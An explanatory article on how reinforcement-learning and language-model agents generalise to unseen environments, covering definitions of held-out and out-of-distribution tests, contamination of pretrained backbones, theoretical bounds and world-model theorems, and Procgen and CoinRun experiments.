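# How trained agents perform in environments they were not trained on

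## What counts as an unseen environment

In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts step by step in an environment and receives information after each action. The environment can be a video game level, a shopping website, a simulated kitchen or a real room with a robot in it. Developers usually train an agent in one set of environments and then use it in another. For example, a company might train a cleaning robot in a few dozen flats and sell it to people who live elsewhere. Researchers call the ability to keep performing in new environments generalisation. They call test environments "unseen" whether they differ from the training ones only in their floor plan or share no rules, images or commands with them. A score "in unseen environments" therefore means little unless the reader knows how those environments differ from the training ones.

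After each move in a maze game, the agent receives an observation (a picture of the maze) and sometimes a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing (say 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise). The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. In nearly all current work, the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. One run, from the first picture to the exit or the step limit, is a rollout, though many papers use "episode" or "trajectory" instead.

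In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many rollouts, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that actions from high-reward rollouts become more probable. Imitation learning needs no reward, only recordings of a person or another agent. The algorithm shifts the weights until the network, given a recorded observation, outputs the recorded action. Many recent agents start from a backbone, a large network already trained on text, images or video, instead of from random weights. Developers then train the backbone with reinforcement learning, imitation learning or both, which at this stage are called reinforcement fine-tuning and supervised fine-tuning. Such a backbone can often play a little before any agent training, which makes it harder to tell what the training added.

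### Families of environments

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem mathematically, starting from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a single environment. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a distribution p over starting states. The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, either up to a fixed number of steps or with later rewards discounted so that the sum stays finite. If the agent sees only part of the state, the model also has an observation function φ.

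An agent trained and tested in a single Markov decision process never has to generalise between environments. The contextual Markov decision process adds a context c, which is drawn from a distribution p(c) at the start of each rollout and stays fixed for the whole rollout. The context may be a random seed, an identification number or a list of physical parameters. It determines the starting states, transitions, observations and rewards, while the set of actions is the same for every context. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with program-generated levels, the context is the level's seed, so each value of c gives one level and the contextual process is the whole family of levels.

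Training then uses one set of contexts, Train, and testing another, Test. Let J(π, C) be the expected return of policy π, averaged over the contexts in a set C. The generalisation gap is

Gap(π) = J(π, Train) − J(π, Test)

A small gap between training and test scores does not prove that an agent is skilled. A policy that presses buttons at random does about equally badly everywhere, so its gap is near zero, and a test set that happens to contain easier levels can hide a real loss in performance. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the test score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. The gap helps to distinguish two algorithms with similar test scores, or to inform someone who wants assurance that an agent will perform about as well after deployment as it did in training.

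An agent with a pretrained backbone calls for a further comparison, with itself before training. If π₀ is the policy before training in the held-in environments and π₁ the policy afterwards, then

Transfer gain = J(π₁, Test) − J(π₀, Test)

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the transfer gain, averaged over environments other than the training one, as "ΔHeld-Out". For a network that starts from random weights, the test score before training, J(π₀, Test), is usually near the lowest possible score, so the transfer gain provides almost no information beyond the test score after training.

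### From a new level to a new domain

In the strict sense, a test case is out of distribution when the process that generated the training cases had zero or negligible probability of producing it. "Held out" is a weaker description, meaning only that the experimenter kept the case out of training, whatever its origin. The table illustrates the distinction with a hypothetical agent that learned to fetch mugs in simulated kitchens.

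| What is new | Example | Out of distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| The level | Another kitchen from the same generator | No, only held out |
| The goal | "Fetch a plate", after training on mugs alone | Yes, if training never sampled such goals |
| Appearance or dynamics | Dim light, a slippery floor | Only outside the range of the training levels |
| Observation or action format | Text in place of camera images, joint angles in place of "turn left" | Yes |
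| The domain | Booking a flight on a website | Yes |

The order follows how much of the interaction changes, but it is rough, since a drastic change of lighting could well hurt an agent more than a new goal would. In the mildest test, an experimenter trains an agent on nearly every seed and holds out a few. Kirk and colleagues say the result rules out memorisation but shows little else about generalisation. They would still make this the standard protocol in reinforcement learning, where researchers have often tested agents in exactly the environment used for training.

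Whether a new goal makes a new environment depends on the definition. In the contextual process, rewards depend on the context c, so the goal can be part of the context, though the agent then usually needs some indication of what the goal is. The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a task as a goal, its constraints, the starting conditions and the success check, and an environment as the set of rules that fixes the available actions, the world's responses, the observations and the feedback. Under these definitions, an agent asked for the first time to fetch a plate in the kitchen where it trained has a new task in an old environment. The paper counts two programs as different environments only if some policy, run in both, would produce a different distribution of observations, actions and feedback, so rewriting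 the hidden code is not enough by itself.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tests agents on goals withheld from training. It uses ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents act through text commands. Training covered four task types, including cleaning and heating objects. The test added two more, Cool and Pick2, which the paper labels out of distribution. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 58.1% of Cool tasks and 36.0% of Pick2 tasks. The label is defensible because training never included those goals. But a cooling task presumably shares much with a heating task, such as finding the object and carrying it to an appliance, so the scores should not be taken as evidence of how agents perform under unfamiliar rules.

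Whether a change in appearance or physics makes an environment unseen depends on the range of the training levels. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulator with two settings, friction and gravity. During training, either setting varies from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is within the training distribution. A test with both at 0.5 is strictly, though only mildly, out of distribution, because training included each value but never the two together. They call this combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 requires extrapolation, because both values are outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement-learning policy to behave correctly at values it was not trained on.

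Environments with new action formats don't fit the formalism of a contextual process, which assumes one set of actions for the whole family. Many networks can't handle them either. For example, a maze policy with four outputs, one per direction, cannot produce a fifth action. A language model can at least write an unfamiliar command because all its actions are text, so a single model can attempt both a household simulator and a shop without any change to its architecture.

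Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, separate held-out tasks of a familiar kind from environments with substantially different tools, states or goals. They call moving from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay "in-domain", and moving from shopping to mathematics "cross-domain", or out of domain. Others draw the boundary elsewhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, give as a central example of generalisation an agent that learned on the website of one airline, Delta, and must then book on that of another, Frontier. That is much the same step as Amazon to eBay. *From Word to World* (2025) goes further and uses "OOD-Seen" for ALFWorld tests that keep the room type and change the layout, which in Kirk and colleagues' terms may be no more than new levels. Zhang, Yang and colleagues rightly object that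 studies claim generalisation at quite different levels of granularity, so the label "OOD" in a results table does not show how much the test environment differed from the training environments.

### One agent, three comparisons

Suppose a developer trains a pretrained backbone on levels of one game. The resulting agent solves 90% of its training levels, 70% of new levels from the same generator, and 30% of the tasks in another game. Before this training, the backbone solved 25% of the tasks in that other game.

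The gap on new levels, 90 − 70 = 20 points, measures how much the agent's success depends on the particular levels it practised on. The gap to the other game, 90 − 30 = 60 points, is how far the agent would fall short if a user moved it there and expected its old success rate. Part of this gap may have nothing to do with transfer, because if the second game is harder, an agent trained directly on it would also fall short of 90%. The transfer gain, 30 − 25 = +5 points, measures whether training on the first game helped the agent in the second.

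None of these figures determines the others. If the untrained backbone had solved 45% of the second game, the gap would still be 60 points, but the transfer gain would be −15, meaning that training had made the backbone worse at that game. Published pairs of scores can also leave the effect of training unclear. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reports that an agent trained on ALFWorld succeeded in 66.7% of unseen ALFWorld environments and 5.7% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. Those two scores alone don't show whether training on household tasks helped or harmed the agent's performance in WebShop.

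A gain of five points can also easily arise by chance. With 100 independent rollouts for each of the two policies, the standard error of the difference between 30% and 25% is about 6 points. With 1,000 rollouts each, it is about 2 points.

### Zero-shot tests and adaptation

A test is zero-shot when the agent receives no training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand. Kirk and colleagues still let the agent adapt during the test by using the full history of the current rollout, so a robot that slips on its first step can walk more carefully on its second, and a language model can read the error message from its last command. The agent's weights stay fixed, and it cannot carry experience from one rollout in the test environment to the next.

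Agents built on language models can carry experience forward as text, which makes it harder to tell whether an environment is still unseen. In *OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an agent plays several rollouts of a game, then a second language model reads the records and rewrites a short page of advice for the next round. No weights change, but only the first round, played without advice, is a zero-shot test of the agent. The later rounds measure how well the whole system learns from practice. All four agents that went through this procedure improved on their opening scores. But written advice raises the same problem of generalisation as trained weights, since improvement on the original task did not by itself predict how well the advice worked on held-out variants.

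Further training updates the weights on data from the new environment, which then becomes part of the training set. Some studies allow further training in one environment and test in another. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents practise in the first game of a series, without demonstrations or game-specific rewards, and then measures their improvement in that game and in a second game of the series. The agents cannot play the second game before the test, so that test is still zero-shot.

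### What the backbone may already have met

All these definitions assume that the experimenter knows which environments the agent has seen. This is true for a network trained from random weights, since its training set is a list of seeds or parameters. Developers who build their own training environments for a language model can also check them for overlap with their evaluations. *Tev* (2026) compared the task prompts of 1,170 generated environments with its evaluation sets and found no shared run of eight or more words. Such a check covers only the material the developers added, not the web data on which somebody else trained the base model. For most commercial models, that data is secret.

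Many studies claim only that an environment was absent from the agent's fine-tuning data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues define generalisability this way, so Frontier's website counts as unseen after fine-tuning on Delta's, even if both were in the backbone's pretraining data. Searching the pretraining data for copies of the test environment would not fully rule out earlier exposure. Test material also enters through blog posts and solution write-ups, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). Walkthroughs can expose a popular game in the same way, and a paraphrase or translation may not match the original text.

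Researchers who cannot inspect a model's training data ask the model about the environment instead. Ashok and colleagues asked frontier models how to progress through several Pokémon games. The models recalled the steps almost perfectly for two official releases, but recalled less than 30% of them for two fan-made games with new regions and mechanics. GPT-5, for instance, recalled that the guards outside one city let the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine in another city, which a human player has to discover by exploring. An agent built on Gemini 3.6 Flash obtained its first creature and reached the next city in the official *Pokémon Red*, but never left the starting town in the fan-made *Pokémon Brown*. Recall is a plausible cause of this difference, but the games also differ in design, which may contribute. In *Brown*, the player must walk to a neighbouring town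 to obtain the first creature.

Knowledge of a game does not always raise the score either. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, GPT-4o showed contamination or hallucination on 3 of 10 questions about specific situations, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of prior knowledge and played better. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) asked models to put shuffled frames from the first level of *Super Mario Bros* back in order. A few did moderately well, but their success at this did not correspond to their ranking as players.

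Building new games is a more direct remedy. Lin and colleagues made twelve and showed screenshots of them to a model. It recognised none of the new games, compared with 67% to 100% of the games in three older benchmarks, but it could still describe the mechanics of half the new ones. They treat this as reduced leakage, but the model may have inferred the rules from the conventions of a familiar genre, such as platform games. Keeping a game secret does not remove such general knowledge, and it is hard to see why a test should exclude it, since developers use a pretrained backbone to get it.

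Keeping test tasks private does prevent models from seeing those specific tasks in advance. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a competition in abstract puzzles, gives leading scores only for task sets that the organisers have not published. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), on the organisers' newer benchmark of interactive games, describes its private games as intentionally out of distribution relative to the public ones. Once a game is public, each new model is more likely to have encountered it in training. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-ceiling results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, some of them from models released after the games. The experiments hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but the paper acknowledges that a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or responds.

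The transfer gain partly controls for what the backbone has memorized about the test environment, because the policies before and after training share that backbone and the memorized information can raise both scores. This control fails when training teaches the agent to use information it had already memorized. For example, a model might be able to reproduce the route through a game but press the wrong buttons. After practice with the buttons of a different game, it might begin to follow the route. Its transfer gain would be large, but most of it would come from the memorized walkthrough.

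## What theory says about learning from a limited set of environments

If two environments look the same during training but require different actions at test, no learner can be right in both without a further assumption. For example, suppose a robot must leave a room by a door or by a longer detour. It scores 1 if it tries the door when the door is open or takes the detour when the door is shut, and 0 otherwise. From where it starts, it can see a lamp but not the door. The lamp is on in 30% of training rollouts. The door is open in 80% of those rollouts and in about 9% of the others, so the robot learns to try the door whenever the lamp is on.

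Two kinds of wiring could produce exactly these data. In building 1, the lamp's circuit unlocks the door. In building 2, the open door switches on the lamp. During the test, a caretaker forces the lamp on and tells the robot so. In building 1, the door is now open 80% of the time, and the robot should try it. In building 2, the lamp no longer indicates whether the door is open. The door is open 30% of the time, as it is on average, and the robot should take the detour.

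The training data are identical in the two buildings, so any learning algorithm produces the same policy in both. Let p be the probability that this policy tries the door when the caretaker has forced the lamp on. Its success rate is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) in building 1 and 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) in building 2. Its regret, the best achievable return minus the return it obtains, is 0.6(1 − p) in building 1 and 0.4p in building 2. The minimax-regret policy, which has the smallest worst-case regret, sets p = 0.6. Its regret is 0.24 in both buildings, and any other value of p makes the regret larger in one of them.

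Training in rooms where someone had already forced the lamp on would help, because the door's behaviour there would reveal the wiring. More rooms like the existing training rooms would not help, nor would a larger network. Without rooms where the lamp was forced on, the designer has to assume something about which environments are likely.

### Uncertainty about the environment

One option is to assume a probability distribution over the environments that might exist. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) starts with such a distribution, called a prior, and updates it on what the training levels reveal. It then treats each test rollout as beginning with a random draw from the updated distribution, with the agent not told which environment was drawn.

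The result is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), where the part of the state hidden from the agent is the identity of the environment. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP because the partial observability comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. They prove that, if the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this imagined process equals its expected return at test.

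The paper's example of the consequences is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can follow a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of every enclosure. Looking works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better policy in new zoos, although it was worse in every training zoo. The map shows where the otters are, but their location is partly hidden from a robot that can't read the map reliably.

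Ghosh and colleagues also turned image classification into a small game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to, until it is right or has used 20 steps. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On new pictures, the agent repeated its first guess at every step, even when that guess was wrong. Two variants matched it in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the categories from most to least probable.

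A version with two labels shows how large the differences can be. Suppose that, given everything the agent learned in training, a new picture has label A with probability 0.6 and label B with probability 0.4. Each guess takes one step.

An agent that always guesses A finishes in one step if the label is A and reaches the 20-step cap if it is B. Its average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6 steps. Without the cap, the average would be infinite.

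An agent without memory can do better by guessing at random. If it guesses A with probability q each time, it needs 1/q guesses on average when the label is A and 1/(1 − q) when it is B. Without a cap, the overall average is

N(q) = 0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q/(1 − q) = √(0.6/0.4) ≈ 1.22, so q ≈ 0.55 and N ≈ 1.98. Ghosh and colleagues show that, in general, the best memoryless policy guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. The exact proportion matters little here, since guessing with a fair coin takes 2 steps on average.

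An agent that remembers its failed guess tries A first and, if that fails, B, which takes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 steps on average. Ghosh and colleagues count wrong guesses instead of steps, which changes the three averages to 8, 0.98 and 0.4 but not their order. A zero-shot test allows this kind of memory within a rollout, and a language-model agent can also carry it in text from one attempt to the next.

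A little randomness helps in the guessing game, but it isn't a general remedy, because an agent may need randomness in some states and none in others. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a branching tree of left and right turns, with the goal at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the top and then keeps going the same way. In a tree with 20 levels of turns, it reaches the goal on half its descents. If it also turned the wrong way 10% of the time at each of the 19 lower levels, it would reach the goal on 0.5 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 7%, of its descents.

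A policy can be optimal in nearly every environment and still do badly on average. Suppose pressing a button earns 1 point per step in 99% of environments and loses 199 points per step in the rest. Always pressing it is optimal in 99% of environments, but averages 0.99 − 1.99 = −1 point per step. Pressing it at random half the time averages −0.5, and never pressing it averages 0.

Computing the epistemic POMDP exactly is infeasible for a video game. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it by training four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels, penalizing each policy for disagreeing with a combined policy. On Procgen, with 200 training levels per game, this method scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in three of four games and about the same in the fourth. In the maze game, four policies without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less, so part of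 the gain came from combining several policies. All four were games where earlier work had found large gaps between scores on training levels and new levels, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four samples are a crude approximation of a full distribution over environments. The scores fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that the policies handle uncertainty as it prescribes.

### Bounds on the loss in new environments

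Another possible assumption is that similar environments reward similar behaviour. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of agents that learn from recorded data, uses a distance d between tasks. It assumes that, for some constant L, no policy's return differs between two tasks by more than L times their distance. If the agent's regret is at most ε on every training task, then

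regret at test ≤ ε + 2L × (distance to the nearest training task)

The factor of 2 arises because moving to the test task can both lower the agent's return and raise the best achievable return, each by up to L times the distance. For example, if ε = 2 points, L = 5 points per unit of distance and the nearest training task is 3 units away, the regret is at most 2 + 2 × 5 × 3 = 32 points.

In this bound, a larger model can reduce only ε, and reducing the second term requires training tasks closer to the test task. The paper cautions that the assumption may fail when tasks differ by abrupt structural changes. This matters in the example of the lamp and the door, where the two wirings call for different actions once the caretaker intervenes. The two test rooms must therefore count as far apart, but the training data doesn't show which of them is far from the training tasks.

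Other bounds depend on how well the training set covers the test environments. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on test performance that rises with the probability that an environment drawn from the whole family was in the training set. With 200 training levels and a million equally likely seeds, that probability is 0.0002, so overlap alone guarantees almost nothing. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents trained on many tasks so that they adapt quickly to a new one. Its bound has one term for the mismatch between training and target environments, and another that shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. Some error remains even with infinitely many tasks, because adapting to each task is itself uncertain. The paper also finds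 that adding tasks may not help unless enough of them are relevant to the target.

Many bounds for neural networks are vacuous, meaning that they permit any score. Two recent papers report bounds that exclude some scores, but for narrower problems. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the dependence between successive steps of a rollout, which violates the independence assumption of classical bounds, and obtains informative guarantees on several continuous-control tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats language models trained on rewards that a program can check. It extends its bound to out-of-distribution evaluation and to multi-turn rollouts, provided that the environment is deterministic or that its randomness can be rewritten as noise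 drawn in advance. It does not cover environments whose transitions change between training and deployment.

### What a successful agent must have learned

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind instead assume that an agent succeeds under a wide range of conditions, and show what it must have learned.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram of which variables directly influence which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a score from a known utility function. The paper's theorem assumes that the decision doesn't alter the variables that determine the score, and that no single policy is best under every distribution of those variables.

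The environment then changes through what Richens and Everitt call local interventions. A local intervention fixes a variable or remaps its values, regardless of any other variable. The caretaker performs one by forcing the lamp on. The theorem also covers random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no further training.

Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ after every such change. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of this kind, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal network of everything that influences the score. The exceptions are finely tuned environments that have zero probability under any smooth distribution. For small δ, the error in the network's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and with zero regret the network is exact. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal network is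 enough to find low-regret policies after such changes.

The proof works by inferring probabilities from the agent's choices. Let r be the probability that the door is open when someone forces the lamp on. An observer who doesn't know r tells the robot that the lamp will be forced on and that, with probability 1 − q, the door will also be forced shut. The door is then open with probability qr, so an optimal robot switches from the detour to the door when qr passes 0.5. In building 1 the robot switches at q = 0.625, so the observer calculates r = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. In building 2 the robot never chooses the door, so the observer uses an intervention that sometimes forces the door open instead of shut, and finds r = 0.3.

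Repeating the procedure with the lamp forced off gives about 0.09 in building 1 and 0.3 again in building 2. The lamp's state changes the door's probability only in building 1, so the lamp controls the door only in that building. The full proof applies the same reasoning backward along each chain of causes that leads to the score.

A robot that handles every such change must therefore have learned the wiring, which the original training data cannot supply. Slides on the paper by Causal Incentives (2024) summarize this as "impossible to learn causal model => impossible to generalize!" That claim is broader than the theorem, which concerns robustness to every local intervention on every variable. If nobody ever touches the lamp, the robot can succeed in new rooms without knowing which way the influence runs. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to require learning only part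 of the causal network.

A more serious restriction for agents is that the decision can't affect the environment. This excludes most reinforcement learning, where each action changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to work without this assumption, but they don't show it.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows actions to change the environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent sees the state in full, and that every state can be reached from every other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The paper also assumes that the agent's probability of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

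Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 when n = 11 and 0.06 when n = 101, so agents that can pursue longer goals must encode more accurate predictions. But an agent may know almost nothing about rare events. For P = 0.001 and n = 101, the error can be as large as 0.005, five times the probability itself.

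The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one option to another. Suppose a push opens a certain door with probability 0.8. The observer asks the agent to push it 100 times, returning to the same spot after each push, and offers two ways to succeed: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's actions show which of the two it is pursuing. As r rises, an optimal agent switches to the first option at about r = 80, the median number of openings, so the switching point gives the probability to within roughly 1/100.

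This argument works only for goals with several steps. An agent that only has to reach a state with its next action needs to know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy gives no useful bound on these probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses two of the theorem's restrictions, that the environment is fully observed and that the agent never acts at random.

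The 2025 theorem is about new goals in a familiar environment, whereas the 2024 theorem is about changes to the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each next state is, even if it doesn't know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It needs to know this once someone intervenes on one of the variables. Success on new goals in a familiar environment is therefore weak evidence about performance in an environment with different rules.

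Both theorems are hard to apply to a particular trained network because they assume a limit on regret that holds in every case. A benchmark measures average success on a sample of cases, and a network that solves 95% of held-out levels may fail completely on one kind of level. In Richens and colleagues' own experiment, which used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one very small environment.

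The theorems also don't show how a network works inside. "World model" here means information that an observer can calculate from the agent's choices, so an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also contain a world model. Richens and colleagues state that their result doesn't show that an agent uses its world model, for instance to plan. Finding out requires experiments on the network. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution.

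## Experiments with new levels of the same game

In many games used to study generalisation, a program generates each level from a random seed. An experimenter trains an agent on levels from a fixed set of seeds, say 500, and then tests it without further training on levels from other seeds.

The training and test levels have the same rules, controls, visual style and average difficulty, so a clear generalisation gap can only come from the agent's dependence on its training levels. The experimenter can also measure how many levels the agent needs to generalise by varying the number of training levels while keeping the amount of practice constant. The design does not test how the agent handles new rules, controls or domains. It also cannot reveal the agent's mistakes about features that all the generator's levels share, because the test levels share them too.

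### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) ran this experiment with CoinRun, a platform game they wrote for it. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching any obstacle ends the rollout, and the coin is the only reward.

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained agents on eight sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth agent had a practically unlimited supply and encountered about 2 million levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps with the PPO algorithm, and the team repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They also compared two image-processing networks, a small one with three layers and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

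| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solve nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. For the deeper network, the gap between these two success rates shrinks from 33 percentage points to 19 with 500 training levels, 7 with 2,000 and 2 with 4,000. The small network still has a gap of 12 points with 4,000. The deeper network does no better than the small one on new levels after training on 100, so its extra capacity helps only when the training levels are varied enough.

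The table also shows a misleadingly small gap of under 2 points for the small network trained on 16,000 levels, compared with 7 for the deeper network trained on 2,000. The deeper network solves more new levels, 90.9% against 87.6%. The small network's gap narrowed partly because its training score fell.

The number of training levels an agent needs to perform equally well on new ones varies a lot between games. In RandomMazes, a second game from the same paper, the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones. The gap fell to about 1 percentage point with 64,000 mazes and disappeared with 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered across platforms, an agent trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on them and 2.2 on new ones. With 25,600 levels, it averaged 12.2 on both.

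In that harder game, the training score fell to 10.4 points as the training set grew to 1,600 levels, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply of levels. The fall is consistent with image classification, where a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to easy levels, which teach skills that help in harder ones. An agent that generalises between its training levels can therefore score better on them than one that learns each level separately.

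Procgen extended the experiment to 16 games, including CoinRun. All show the agent a 64 × 64 pixel image and accept the same 15 actions. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones.

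One such training run took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so repeating the full curve for each new method would take a lot of computing time. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels in the hard version of the games, or 200 in the easy version. They chose 500 because generalisation only begins to appear around that number. A standard Procgen score therefore measures how well a method generalises from a limited number of levels. The same method might do much better in the same game if it were trained on more levels.

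Another experiment tested the older practice of training on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in Atari games. Each agent began every rollout on the first level and moved to the next when it completed one. In most games, agents learned to play the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the levels then came in a random order, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

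### Larger networks, regularisation and altered images

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues tried several kinds on agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. They used an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; and batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals. They also tried image augmentation, which here meant covering random rectangles of each picture with random colours so that the network could not depend on any one patch.

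Dropout, the L2 penalty, augmentation and batch normalisation each raised the score on new levels, though dropout helped less than the L2 penalty. Combining all of them except dropout was only slightly better than using the best of those three alone. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the methods address similar causes of overfitting. If so, adding more of them won't close the gap between scores on training levels and new levels.

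Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these. In one version, a random action sometimes replaced the agent's choice. In another, the training algorithm gave a larger bonus to policies that spread their probability over several actions. Randomness probably helped because CoinRun has little of its own. An agent can succeed in training by memorising a sequence of moves, and an occasional random move breaks the sequence. Cobbe and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in games that are already unpredictable. The agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the L2 penalty, which makes the methods harder to compare.

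Larger networks generalised better, although one might expect them to memorise more. A version of IMPALA-CNN with more layers and twice as many channels (the parallel image filters in each layer) did better than the original on new CoinRun levels, but further increases in size helped less. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the channels, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 and 16. The larger networks learned faster and scored higher on new levels, though the gains were much larger in some games than in others. The three-layer network almost completely failed to learn in these experiments.

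### Scores that are no better than chance

Researchers still use the Procgen protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains agents on the first 200 levels of each game in easy mode and tests them on an unlimited number of later levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses recorded play from 200 levels to train a network that simulates the game. The protocol doesn't include the score an agent would get by pressing buttons at random, and in some games that score changes how one should read the results.

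In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) measured this random score in eight of the games and compared it with the scores of agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps. The agents first chose each action at random, using the probabilities their trained policy gave to the possible actions. In the game miner, they averaged 5.93 on new levels, while random play averaged 1.17. When the same networks always took their most probable action, the average dropped to 0.60, and all six trained agents did worse than random play. In another game, fruitbot, the same change raised the average from 22.9 to 25.8.

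A policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation can repeat a failing move until time runs out, whereas random play would eventually find the exit. The clothing-recognition agent of Ghosh and colleagues failed in the same way. Keshari considers such repetition a plausible explanation but did not test it separately. Another possible cause is that several of the 15 buttons do the same thing, so the agent may not choose the best move because its probability is split between them. But adding up the probabilities of equivalent buttons did not help, and the agents still did worse than random play in miner.

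Earlier studies mostly avoided the problem, perhaps unintentionally. Keshari examined the code of twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which test on new levels. All eleven sample actions from the policy's probabilities, but in nine of them the evaluation code doesn't explicitly specify this.

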